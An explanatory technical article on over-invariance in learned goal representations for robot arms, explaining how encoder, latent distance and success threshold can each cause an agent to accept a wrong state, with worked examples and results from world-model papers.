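# Over-invariance in learned goal representations: when an agent's measure of success ignores what the person cared about

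## From a goal image to a reward

Over-invariance is a fault in the learned measure that an agent, such as a robot arm, uses to judge whether it has reached its goal. A person gives the agent a goal image, which is a picture of the state the person wants. A neural network called an encoder turns the goal image and the current camera image each into a list of numbers, and the agent counts a small distance between the lists as success. The measure is over-invariant if the numbers barely change when something the person cares about changes, such as the position of a small object. The agent can then stop in the wrong state and still count it as success.

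The example throughout is a robot arm over a table that holds a large tray and a small red block. The goal image shows the block on the left of the tray, with the arm resting to one side. The person wants the red block on the left and does not care about the tablecloth or the shadows.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number that scores each state. Writing a reward for the block by hand requires tracking the block's coordinates, and the next task needs a new formula. A goal image avoids much of this engineering because the person only has to supply a new picture for each task. But the system still needs a way to compute a number from the goal image and a picture of the current state.

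### Why not compare the pixels?

The simplest score is the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. In an invented but realistic example, the camera image is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and the block covers 144 of them. Moving the block from left to right changes 288 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. An arm that stops slightly out of place might change 2,000, and a new tablecloth 30,000. If every changed pixel counts the same, the misplaced arm adds about seven times as much to the score as the misplaced block, and the harmless tablecloth adds about a hundred times as much.

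*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in real robots that planned by predicting future video frames. The arm and its shadows accounted for most of the pixel error, so the planner often matched the arm to its position in the goal image and ignored smaller objects. One remedy was to have the user click on the object and its destination.

A learned encoder does not always give a better distance measure than raw pixels. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) reported that pixel distance worked reasonably well in a simulated task where a robot had to lay a string of pearls in a given shape. The median final error was 0.54 with pixel distance, 0.59 with distance in the latent space of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and rebuild them), and 0.27 with a success classifier inferred from five example images. The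 paper also found pixel distance a poor metric on real images with unfamiliar objects, and described the pearl result as unlikely to carry over.

### Distance between latent states

The usual replacement for pixel distance puts an encoder *f* in front of the comparison. It maps an image *s* to a vector *f(s)*, the latent state, which typically has a few hundred numbers or, in larger models, a grid of such vectors. The reward is the negative latent distance to the goal image *g*:

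r(s, g) = −‖f(s) − f(g)‖

The reward is zero when the two latent states coincide and falls as they move apart.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) is an early and influential version. The researchers first let a robot act at random and collected images, 10,000 for most of the simulated tasks. They then trained a variational autoencoder on these images. This kind of autoencoder also keeps its latent states close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so they could draw random latent vectors and use them as imagined goals. The robot practised reaching these goals, with a reward based on latent distance, and no person had to set the exercises. At test time, the encoder converted a real goal image into a latent goal, which the robot pursued in the same way.

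A physical robot arm trained with latent distance as its reward pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 test runs. A baseline that used pixel error left the puck 14.9 cm away. The baseline also had to learn its actions from raw pixels, so the reward alone does not explain the gap. When Nair and colleagues changed only the reward in a simulated pushing test, latent distance still led to faster learning than pixel error.

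In the physical experiment, the robot had no access to the puck's true position during training, so the learning curve for that task plots the latent reward itself. If the encoder had left out the puck, the curve could still have risen as the arm moved to its goal position. The evidence that the puck moved to its goal comes from distances the researchers measured by hand.

A graded reward tells an agent which of two states is better. It does not tell the agent when to stop. For that, a designer can add a success threshold ε:

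r(s, g) = 1 if ‖f(s) − f(g)‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise

Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, used this form for simulated arms that had to plug in an audio cable, with encoded state readings in place of camera images. They set ε from successful demonstrations, using the mean distance the latent state moved over five or ten time steps plus some number of standard deviations. Too short a window made ε so tight that it missed good states, and too long a window rewarded too many false positives. They also pointed out that a plug within ε of its target configuration may still not be plugged in, and they kept the simulator's own reward for the finished task.

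The threshold is a distance in latent space, but the person's success tolerance is a physical error, such as 2 cm, and the formula doesn't relate the two.

### Planning with a latent world model

Nair and colleagues trained a policy, a network that outputs actions directly. Much recent work instead searches for actions using a latent world model, which combines an encoder with a predictor of how actions change the latent state. The reward formula is almost unchanged, but it now serves as an objective to minimise.

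*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that learns to predict future latent states instead of future pixels. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns a 224 by 224 image into 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million parameters and takes recent latent states and an action to output the next latent state. The model is trained on recorded images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. One term of the loss penalises prediction errors, and another prevents the encoder from mapping every image to the same point.

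To act, the system searches with the cross-entropy method, which is a disciplined form of guessing:

1. The encoder converts the current image and the goal image into latent states.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. Each covers 25 time steps, in five blocks of five.
3. For each sequence, the predictor starts from the current latent state and steps forward block by block to a predicted final latent state.
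4. The planner computes the squared latent distance from each predicted end to the goal.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, moves the distribution towards them and draws 300 more. This repeats up to 30 times on the block-pushing task and 10 times on the others.
6. The robot carries out the resulting plan, takes a new picture, and the whole procedure starts again.

A single plan can therefore involve 9,000 imagined futures. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best one, but it often finds a good one. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, Maes and colleagues reported 96% success for goals 25 steps away.

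Larger systems use the same recipe on real hardware. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on about 62 hours of robot video that controlled arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. In reaching tests, the model brought the gripper to within 4 cm of the position in the goal image. It executes only the first action of each plan before planning again, and it sums absolute differences where LeWorldModel squares them. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the predictor from 22 million to 8 billion parameters while keeping the encoder fixed, and found that success on a real arm rose with size. A bigger predictor can forecast latent states more accurately, but it cannot restore a feature that the encoder left out of the goal's latent state.

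In all of these planners, the latent distance alone ranks the candidates. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only signal that guides the planner to the goal. The benchmark, however, uses a different measure of success. In a block-stacking test from *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026), a trial succeeds when the object is within 4 cm of its goal position and the robot's hand is within 2 cm. The planner isn't given these tolerances, so it can succeed reliably only if the plan with the smallest latent distance also meets them. Hara and Suzuki observe that the usual training loss has no term to ensure this.

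Suppose the planner in the tray example compares two candidates. The first slides the block to the left and leaves the arm 3 cm from its pose in the goal image. The second matches the arm's pose exactly but never touches the block. A person would choose the first. If the block contributes little to the latent state, the second has the lower cost and the planner picks it, even when the predictor has forecast both outcomes perfectly. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* that learned whole-image distances can still favour the arm over the object.

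Latent distance has another weakness that is easy to confuse with over-invariance. In a maze, a ball just across a wall from its goal can look nearly right even though the route there is long. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied such cases in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, and raised success in a two-room task from 27 to 49 of 50 trials by adjusting only the cost. The encoder had kept the information about the ball, but the latent distance was a poor measure of how far the ball still had to travel. An agent with this problem gets stuck on the way to the goal, whereas an agent with an over-invariant representation can arrive somewhere wrong and still measure a distance of zero.

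### Two opposite errors

The encoder *f* is invariant to a feature, such as the colour of the block, if changing only that feature leaves the latent state unchanged, so that *f(s′) = f(s)* for two states *s* and *s′* that differ only in that feature. Designers often want invariance to distractors, which are visible features that the task does not depend on, such as the tablecloth. Over-invariance is exact or nearly exact invariance to a feature that the task depends on.

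Over-invariance produces false successes, which are states that count as the goal under the learned measure but not for the person. Suppose a correct arrangement lies at latent distance *d* from the goal, and moving the block to the wrong side shifts the latent state by δ. By the triangle inequality, the wrong arrangement lies at most *d* + δ from the goal, so it passes whenever *d* + δ is below the success threshold ε. If the invariance is exact, δ is zero and the wrong arrangement passes whenever the correct one does, so tightening the threshold cannot reject one without rejecting the other.

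Two toy encoders make opposite errors. Encoder A records the arm's position, the block's side, the block's colour and the tablecloth. Encoder B records only the positions of the arm and the tray. Each recorded difference adds 1 to the latent distance, and the success threshold is 0.5. The arm is in its goal pose in every row.

| Scene | Person's verdict | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
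| Red block on the left, old tablecloth | right | 0, accepts | 0, accepts |
| Red block on the left, new tablecloth | right | 1, rejects | 0, accepts |
| Red block on the right, old tablecloth | wrong | 1, rejects | 0, accepts |
| Blue block on the left, old tablecloth | wrong | 1, rejects | 0, accepts |

Encoder A has distractor sensitivity, because the new tablecloth makes a correct state look wrong. Encoder B is over-invariant, and accepts a block that is on the wrong side or the wrong colour because it doesn't record either property. It ignores the new tablecloth for the same reason. An encoder that recorded the arm, the side and the colour would get all four rows right, but it would fail if someone asked the robot to change the tablecloth.

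One advantage of encoder A over B is that it is a sufficient representation, meaning that it keeps apart any two states the task requires the agent to treat differently. Sufficiency alone does not guarantee a good reward. The raw image is sufficient whenever the camera can see everything that matters, yet pixel distance is a poor reward. In a usable measure, differences that matter should also exceed the threshold, and differences that don't matter should stay below it. Pixel distance fails both requirements, since the tablecloth accounts for 30,000 changed pixels and the block for only 288.

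The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. When the tablecloth is new, the robot keeps working at a finished job or never reports that it is done, which is a visible nuisance. When the block is on the wrong side, the robot stops, reports success and logs a latent distance close to zero. Somebody has to check the block without using the encoder to discover the mistake.

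## Three places where a feature can be lost: encoder, distance and threshold

When someone finds the red block on the wrong side of the tray, they can't tell from the robot's log which part of the measure failed. The encoder may have left the block's position out of the latent state. The latent state may include the position, but the distance may give it almost no weight. Or the distance may separate right states from wrong ones well enough, but the designer may have set the threshold too high.

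These faults look alike from outside but need different repairs. Adjusting the threshold can't help if the latent state doesn't contain the block's position, and retraining the encoder is wasted effort if the position is already there.

### A worked example

Let *a* be the arm's error and *b* the block's error, both in centimetres, and suppose that the squared latent distance to the goal works out as

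D = a² + 0.01 b²

An arm 3 cm from its goal pose, with the block in the right place, scores 9. An arm exactly at its goal pose, with the block 20 cm away, scores 0.01 × 400 = 4. If the success threshold on D is 5, the system accepts the wrong state and rejects the right one. A planner that minimises D without a threshold also prefers the wrong state, because 4 is less than 9.

Because the block affects D, a tight enough threshold will reject a misplaced block. A threshold T accepts arm errors up to √T and block errors up to 10√T. If the person allows the block 2 cm of error, T has to be 0.04, which also requires the arm to be within 2 mm of the goal pose, even though the person doesn't care about the arm. Most correct arrangements would then fail. If the block is erased, D = a², and no threshold helps, as with any exact invariance.

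The table compares these two measures with one that gives the block plenty of weight but has a threshold of 500.

| Fault | Squared distance | Arm 3 cm off, block right | Arm right, block 20 cm off | Effect of a tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder erases the block | a² | 9 | 0 | Never rejects the wrong state |
| Distance underweights the block | a² + 0.01b² | 9 | 4 | Rejects the wrong state only along with the right one |
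| Threshold is too loose | 0.01a² + b² | 0.09 | 400 | Rejects the wrong state and keeps the right one |

In the bottom row, lowering the threshold from 500 to 4 limits the block's error to 2 cm while still allowing the arm to be off by 20 cm. In the middle row, a different distance on the same latent state fixes the problem, but someone has to know which weights to change. Nair and colleagues tried weighting the latent dimensions unequally, basing the weights on the encoder's probability distribution rather than on any task, but plain Euclidean distance worked better.

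### A test for each fault

All the tests need the true positions of things, which a simulator supplies for free and a real laboratory has to measure.

A probe tests whether the encoder has erased a feature. A researcher freezes the encoder, collects latent states along with the block's true positions, and trains a simple model, usually linear, to predict the position from the latent state. The probe is usually scored by R², the share of the variation in position that it explains on new images. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average position. A high score shows that the information survived the encoder, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was lost, because the position may be there in a form that a linear model cannot read. Even a probe with a high R² can follow the block across the whole table and still miss its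 exact position by more than the task's tolerance.

A probe can recover an underweighted feature, but a comparison of distances can reveal the underweighting. The researcher takes many pairs of states and correlates the latent distance between them with the physical distance. The correlation r is 1 if latent distance increases exactly linearly with physical distance, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation instead depends only on how the two distances rank the pairs.

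A planner only ranks candidates, so a more direct test is to take pairs of states in which one is physically closer to the goal and count how often the latent distance puts them in the wrong order. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

Comparing the distances of right and wrong states from the goal shows whether a different threshold could fix the mistakes. If every right state is closer to the goal than every wrong one, a threshold between the farthest right state and the nearest wrong state sorts them all correctly, and any remaining mistakes come from where the designer put the threshold. If a wrong state is closer to the goal than a right one, every threshold that accepts the right state also accepts the wrong one.

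With a latent world model, the error may also come from the predictor, which may forecast the wrong outcome. Researchers can rule this out by encoding images of real outcomes instead of using predicted latent states. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this for their maze by rendering the ball at each legal position and comparing each image with the goal.

### A threshold that is too loose

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into a threshold problem on a real robot arm. They used a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to judge from video whether the robot had completed its task. They labelled 40 attempts by hand, 22 as successes and 18 as failures. With a plain yes or no, the model accepted eight of the failures and rejected seven of the successes.

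The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives dropped substantially. The model had scored the seven rejected successes wrongly, and the stricter rule could not recover them, because an attempt that doesn't get a plain "yes" won't reach 0.8 either.

Human judgements can also show where to put a threshold. In *Planning with the Views* (2026), an agent had to submit a viewpoint matching a target view, and expert annotators judged whether the two views showed the same place. A tolerance of 0.5 m and 30 degrees matched their judgements best, with an accuracy of 0.92. At 1 m and 30 degrees, the share of accepted views that the annotators also accepted fell to 0.72, and at 1 m and 60 degrees it fell below 0.6. The looser tolerances accepted almost no additional correct views.

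Physical measures of success also depend on thresholds. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined robot benchmarks that judge success by comparing true positions in the simulator with hand-set limits. All five failures of one control model, π0.5, lay within 4 mm of the limit, so a slightly looser limit would have changed its success rate. To check whether a criterion is too loose, Hara and Suzuki count how many states from unrelated recordings would pass as the goal.

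### A position that is readable but hard to use

The clearest example for separating losses in the encoder from losses in the distance is TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. The camera looks down from above, and only the dot's position changes the picture. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

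The encoder preserved position almost perfectly, since a linear probe fitted to 350 images recovered it from 150 others with an R² of 0.9922. But over 7,140 pairs of positions, the correlation between latent distance and true distance was only 0.426, and the relation was strong only for close pairs. Mean latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to about 20 at 60 to 80 units, then stayed almost flat and fell slightly beyond 120 units. A planner minimizing latent distance could therefore move away from a distant goal. Of the 37 failed attempts, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

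Singh then replaced the cost function and kept the encoder and predictor unchanged. The new cost function was a small network that estimates how many steps separate two images, trained on recordings where counting frames gives the true number. Success on the 100-step goals rose from 13 to 49 of 50 attempts (26% to 98%).

Recovering the position accounts for only part of this gain. When Singh used the probe to decode positions and scored plans by the straight-line distance between them, success reached 88%. Straight-line distance does not reflect the wall between the rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Singh concludes that the learned cost reflects reachability, meaning how many steps the trip takes. This plausibly explains the last ten points, although they represent only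 five attempts.

On the weights that the original LeWorldModel team released, however, the learned cost did worse than decoded positions. It raised success from 14% to 34%, while decoded positions raised it to 70%. That model's predictor was less accurate, and its predicted latent states had drifted away from those of real images. The learned cost performed poorly on such states, even after Singh included some in its training.

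Singh's evidence covers one very simple environment and four trained models, with a single training seed for each. The models with good distances also differed from those with bad distances in several training settings, so the study doesn't establish why latent distance flattens out. One clue is that the latent states in the main model varied along roughly 68 independent directions, when two are enough to locate a dot, and variation along the others also adds to the distance.

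You et al. independently reached the same diagnosis. In their TwoRoom tests, latent distance ranked positions well when they were within 12 pixels of the goal, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, but over the whole arena the correlation was −0.17. They replaced the straight-line latent distance with the shortest route through a network of neighbouring latent states from the training data. Success on the farthest goals rose from 27% to 95%. It also rose by about 15 points on the farthest goals of two tasks with objects, cube moving and Push-T. The new distance still did better when the researchers replaced the predictor with the simulator, so the gain did not come only from compensating for prediction errors.

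As in the maze, this fault leaves the agent stuck before it reaches the goal but does not produce false success. A dot that scores near zero in TwoRoom has reached the goal, and there is no large arm in the picture to outweigh the dot.

### A misplaced cube with the lower cost

A simulated task called Cube is closer to the tray example. A robot arm has to move a cube to within 4 cm of its position in the goal image. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed a failed attempt by LeWorldModel from the same starting state. The original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, but the planner had also evaluated a sequence of actions that would have left it 1.49 cm away.

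The researchers ran both in the simulator and encoded images of what actually happened. The failure had a cost of 207.37 and the success 345.24, so the planner would have chosen the failure even with a perfect predictor.

The arm does not seem to be to blame, because a standardised physical distance that covers the arm, gripper and cube together was also smaller for the success (0.473) than for the failure (2.026). Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their replays do not isolate a single internal cause. In another failed attempt, the costs of the encoded outcomes were in the right order, at 81.32 for the success and 227.16 for the failure. The predicted costs were in the wrong order, at 55.00 for the success and 2.87 for the failure, so the fault in that case lay with the predictor.

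To find out how common such reversals are, Zeng and colleagues define *physical distinguishability collapse*:

1. Pick a state, and sort other states by their physical distance from it.
2. Draw one state from the nearest quarter and one from the farthest quarter.
3. Count a collapse if the latent distance to the far state is no greater than the latent distance to the near one.

The collapse rate is the percentage of such comparisons that fail. For LeWorldModel on Cube it was 45.51%, so latent distance separated the nearest quarter of states from the farthest only slightly better than chance.

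The collapse rate measures only order, so a high rate doesn't show that a feature has been erased. LeWorldModel's rate in TwoRoom was even higher, at 47.68%, yet Singh could read the dot's position from the released weights with an R² of 0.9627. A high rate is a reason to run a probe, which is still needed to test whether the feature is there.

Zeng and colleagues propose a repair called PhyLatent, which adds five terms to the training loss. One trains the encoder to produce latent states from which a small network can recover physical quantities supplied by the simulator, such as the positions of the arm and the cube. Another penalises sensitivity to brightness and colour, and a third penalises predicting similar futures from different actions. Planning does not use the extra networks and still relies on ordinary latent distance.

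The collapse rate on Cube fell from 45.51% to 32.82%, and planning success rose from 69.67% to 81.67%. These averages don't show how much success depends on how far the cube has to travel. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues sorted trials by that distance. In the easiest quarter, the cube had to move less than half a millimetre, and both models succeeded every time. In the hardest quarter, it had to move 20 to 50 cm, and LeWorldModel succeeded in 26.67% of trials and PhyLatent in 60%. A measure that ignores the object can therefore still score well on a benchmark where many objects barely have to move.

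The collapse rate is only loosely related to success. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a pose, the rate fell from 47.60% to 33.46% but success did not improve. On Cube, dropping the terms for different actions lowered the rate further, to 27.26%, but success stayed at about 81%. The R² of a probe for the cube's pose rose only from 0.779 to 0.789, while the R² for the hand's pose rose from 0.654 to 0.982. So the repair doesn't seem to have worked mainly by restoring lost information about the cube.

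The comparison uses one trained model per method and task, so some of the 12-point gain may come from random variation in training. The repair also reduced success in another test. When Zeng and colleagues changed the background in Reacher, LeWorldModel succeeded in 63% of trials and PhyLatent in 28%.

### The arm outweighs the object

Sakib and colleagues measured the weights directly. In nine object tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they placed the arm and the object independently, in 30 arrangements per task. For each arrangement, they compared the image distance produced by moving only the hand by 5 cm with the distance produced by leaving only the object off target by the task's success tolerance.

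The tested planner uses image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. With these features, the small hand error counted 2.6 to 14 times as much as the missed object. With raw pixels the ratio was 6.3 to 35, so the learned features reduced the imbalance without removing it. Three other large encoders also gave the hand error more weight, except in one task where CLIP weighted the two errors equally.

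The same frozen DINOv2 features still encoded the object's position. A linear readout located it with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success tolerance, which is precise enough to tell success from failure in most cases. But the robot, which filled about half of the image, accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance. LeWorldModel showed a similar pattern on Push-T. A probe could read the block's position with an R² of 0.98, but latent distance ordered states correctly by block progress only 54% of the time. Both results match the middle row of the table above and were measured on real encoders.

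Sakib and colleagues tested how the imbalance affects a planner by replacing the predictor with an exact copy of the simulator. With perfect forecasts and the original cost function, the planner failed all 72 attempts across six object tasks. It succeeded in 96% of attempts at a task that only required the arm to reach a point behind a wall.

They then trained a new cost function on the same frozen features to estimate the distance from the hand to the object before contact, and from the object to its goal afterwards. They trained it on states the planner had visited, and mean success on the six tasks rose from 0% to 68%. With only 12 attempts per task, individual results were erratic, and success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25% between two rounds of training. Still, most attempts succeeded after changing only the cost function, which is strong evidence that the information was in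 the features.

When the learned predictor was used again, the gain disappeared and success fell to nearly zero, because the predicted latent states were too imprecise about the moment of contact. Changing the distance is enough only if the predictor also predicts the object accurately.

Researchers had noticed the arm's dominance earlier with a different distance, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two latent vectors and ignores their lengths. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), which introduced a goal-reaching agent called LEXA, pointed out that a cosine reward encourages the agent to match the entire goal image, including the robot, and proposed using the number of time steps between two images instead.

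*Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2024) compared both versions on four tasks. The cosine version did best on Reacher, where only the arm moves. It failed on the three tasks with an object, where the agent matched the arm's pose before the smaller object's position. The time-step version also generally did poorly, which the researchers attributed to a need for more data. A version that kept a separate latent state for each object, and rewarded only the match for the relevant one, beat both on all three object tasks.

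### When the encoder itself loses a small target

In the cases so far, a probe could still find the object, but Ferraro and colleagues also describe a loss that happens earlier. They trained Dreamer, a world model that learns by reconstructing its camera images, on a version of Reacher with a coloured marker at the target, and varied the marker's size. When the marker was less than about 5 pixels across, the model reconstructed its position poorly and the arm struggled to reach the target. The model did no better with a single-pixel marker than when it was given the target as a short list of coordinates, which it also failed to retain.

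The researchers tested this explanation by passing the coordinates directly to the policy and its reward, bypassing the bottleneck. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, the mean score over four tasks rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Changing the distance or threshold could not have done the same, because the latent state contained little information about the target.

Giving the target more weight in the reconstruction loss also helped, though the best weight depended on the task. An ordinary reconstruction loss weights a feature roughly in proportion to the pixels it covers, so a small block has little influence on what the encoder learns, regardless of which distance is chosen later.

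## Training losses that drop objects

Engineers choose a loss, which is a number that training reduces, and the encoder learns to record whatever lowers it. The encoder can leave out a small object because recording it would hardly lower the loss, even though engineers rarely specify anything for it to ignore.

### Nine pixels against a change of light

The usual loss for an autoencoder is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the true and the rebuilt brightness, averaged over all pixels. Take a grey-scale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and put a white block of 3 by 3 pixels on a black table. If the rebuilt image leaves the block out, nine pixels are wrong by 1 each, and the error is

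9 × 1² / 4096 ≈ 0.0022

If the rebuilt image has the block in the right place but is too bright by 0.05 everywhere, the error is 0.05² = 0.0025. A missing block therefore produces a slightly smaller error than a 5% change in brightness. That comparison assumes full contrast between the block and the table, which makes the error from a missing block as large as it can be. If the block differs from the table by only half the brightness range, leaving it out produces an error of about 0.00055, the same as a brightness shift of 2.3%.

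The loss of a variational autoencoder also includes a term that rises with the amount of information in the latent state. Recording the block's position lowers the total loss only if it reduces the pixel error by more than it increases this term.

Atari games make good tests because a ball or a missile can cover only a handful of pixels and still decide the game. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained encoders on 22 games and used linear probes to read out the true game variables. They scored the probes by F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For the positions of small objects, a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the screen, scored 0.18, no better than the 0.19 of an encoder with random, untrained weights. A model that predicted the pixels of the next frame scored 0.31, but an encoder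 trained directly with the true variables as labels scored 0.66.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) measured how such an omission affects play. The researchers gave an agent that already played Pong well an autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the real frames. The autoencoder mostly left out the ball because it was so small, and the agent's average score fell from 14 to −8. When the researchers changed the loss to put more weight on the parts of the image that affected the agent's decisions, the score returned to 14.

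*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The paper's pixel-based world model reconstructed the background but none of the foreground, and most of its latent states converged to a single point.

A network's capacity also affects whether it drops objects. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest version of a reconstructing world model often omitted the ball when predicting future frames of Breakout, while a larger version drew the ball in most of them. A network with enough capacity may still encode a feature that lowers the loss only slightly.

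### Variety can come from anywhere

A JEPA never rebuilds the image, so its loss doesn't count pixels directly. The loss that Maes and colleagues use for LeWorldModel has two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the latent state of the next image, and ẑₜ₊₁ is the predictor's forecast of it from earlier latent states and actions. The second term, SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularizer), prevents collapse, in which the encoder makes every forecast perfect by mapping all images to the same point. It projects a batch Z of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far their distribution along each direction departs from a standard bell curve, so a collapsed encoder gets a large penalty.

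SIGReg is computed only from latent states, not from the scenes they represent. Suppose the recordings differ in lighting *u* and block position *v*, both follow a standard bell curve across the data, and the latent state is a single number. An encoder that outputs either *u* or *v* satisfies SIGReg exactly.

Since the other terms are equal, the prediction term determines which encoder gets the lower loss. If a feature's values at consecutive steps have correlation ρ, the best linear forecast has an average squared error of 1 − ρ². Lighting that stays fixed throughout each recording has ρ = 1, so its error is zero. A block that moves unpredictably with ρ = 0.9 has an error of 0.19, so an encoder that records the block gets a higher loss than one that records the lighting.

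LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers, but that doesn't guarantee that it includes the block's position, because the encoder can fill the spare numbers with other functions of the lighting. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses the fact that if a bell-shaped feature with simple random dynamics has a correlation of ρ from one step to the next, a suitably chosen polynomial of degree *d* in that feature has a correlation of ρᵈ. A slowly drifting feature with ρ = 0.99 therefore supplies ten functions that are all more predictable than the block's position, since even the lowest correlation among them, 0.99¹⁰ or about 0.904, is higher than the block's. These functions are uncorrelated with one another, which is enough to satisfy some anti-collapse terms. SIGReg also requires a joint bell shape, which ten polynomials of one feature don't have,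 but in practice training satisfies SIGReg only approximately.

Experiments show the same bias towards things that don't move. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) used images of three dots, including one that never moved and one that moved in response to actions. JEPAs with two different anti-collapse methods captured only the stationary dot, even after the researchers tuned each method. A model trained with a reconstruction loss captured both the stationary dot and the controlled one.

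*Predictive Closure* (2026) explains such results by how much uncertainty each feature adds to the forecast. A background that is fixed within each sequence adds none, while one that changes at random in every frame adds all of its randomness, so the encoder leaves the random background out and has room for the moving object. A still tablecloth that differs between recordings is therefore a worse distractor than flickering noise. *Predictive Closure* also points to a world model of Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) explains slow noise in much the same way, saying that its differences between recordings supply the variety and its constancy within a recording makes it easy to predict.

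The 2022 work showed that an encoder could reach zero loss by copying a fixed background. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove that such an encoder has a lower loss than one that records something useful. It argues, under weaker assumptions, that the background-copying encoder does have the lower loss. Its argument can't distinguish the background from a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan.

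The on-screen clock caused this problem in the Atari game Boxing. Anand and colleagues tested a contrastive method, which learns by picking the true later frame out of a set of frames, and the clock is nearly enough to identify that frame. A probe recovered the clock with an F1 of 0.79 but the player's vertical position with an F1 of only 0.04. The model that predicted pixels lost more of the clock, with an F1 of 0.27, and less of the position, with an F1 of 0.43.

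Klindt and colleagues proved, however, that a JEPA with SIGReg recovers every variable of the scene, up to a rotation, if the variables are independent, bell-shaped and equally predictable, and the latent state has exactly as many numbers as there are variables. Real recordings break these conditions. In the paper's experiments with eight variables and a smaller latent state, the encoder kept as many variables as the latent state had numbers and mostly lost the others. Which ones it keeps is still an open question.

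They also trained an encoder on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, a linear readout recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. On recordings of a trained policy, with pairs of frames one step apart, the R² was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it was 0.80 and 0.78. The joint with the R² of −0.03 was the slightly faster one, as the bias towards slow features would suggest. But with frames 16 steps apart, the faster joint was recovered better than the slower one, so slowness can't be the whole explanation.

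Maes and colleagues interrupted recordings in three environments by moving an object to a random place or abruptly changing its colour, then measured how far the next latent state was from the predicted one. Moving the object raised this error significantly in all three environments. Changing its colour raised the error less, and the rise was not statistically significant. This may be because colour never varied in the training data. An encoder that has only seen red blocks may have little in its latent state to distinguish a blue one.

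### A model that tracks the wrong ball

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) built a small test in which the model's representation keeps the wrong object. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls. A red ball moves only when the agent acts on it, and the agent must move it to a target without hitting the white ball. The researchers trained LeWorldModel on this scene and compared the latent distance between pairs of images with the distance each ball had moved.

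The Spearman correlation was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent has to control. The latent states were well spread out, so SIGReg had worked as intended. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder *lazy*, to distinguish it from a collapsed one.

The bias towards slow features does not obviously predict this outcome, since the white ball, unlike the red one, never stops moving. But the predictor can extrapolate the white ball's path from earlier frames, whereas it must learn what actions do to forecast the red ball's path. It's unclear which difference mattered. A probe might still have found some information about the red ball in the latent state.

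The repair is an auxiliary head, a small extra network that has to compute the balls' bounding boxes from the latent state during training. A bounding box *b* lists an object's horizontal and vertical position, width and height. Several identical white balls cause a difficulty, because the boxes have no natural order, and a head that has to name "ball 1" and "ball 2" would get contradictory lessons. Adding up the positions removes the order but also loses information: balls at 2 and 8 have the same sum as balls at 4 and 6. Zhu and colleagues instead add up waves. For each of several fixed frequencies ω, the head has to output

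Σ cos(ω · bᵢ) and Σ sin(ω · bᵢ)

where the sums run over the identical balls. At a frequency of 1, the cosines for positions 2 and 8 add up to −0.56, and those for 4 and 6 to 0.31. A handful of frequencies, giving 18 numbers in all, separates most arrangements. The head's error becomes part of the loss for both the encoder and the predictor, and the researchers discard the head after training. They call it a Fourier head, after the mathematics of decomposing signals into waves.

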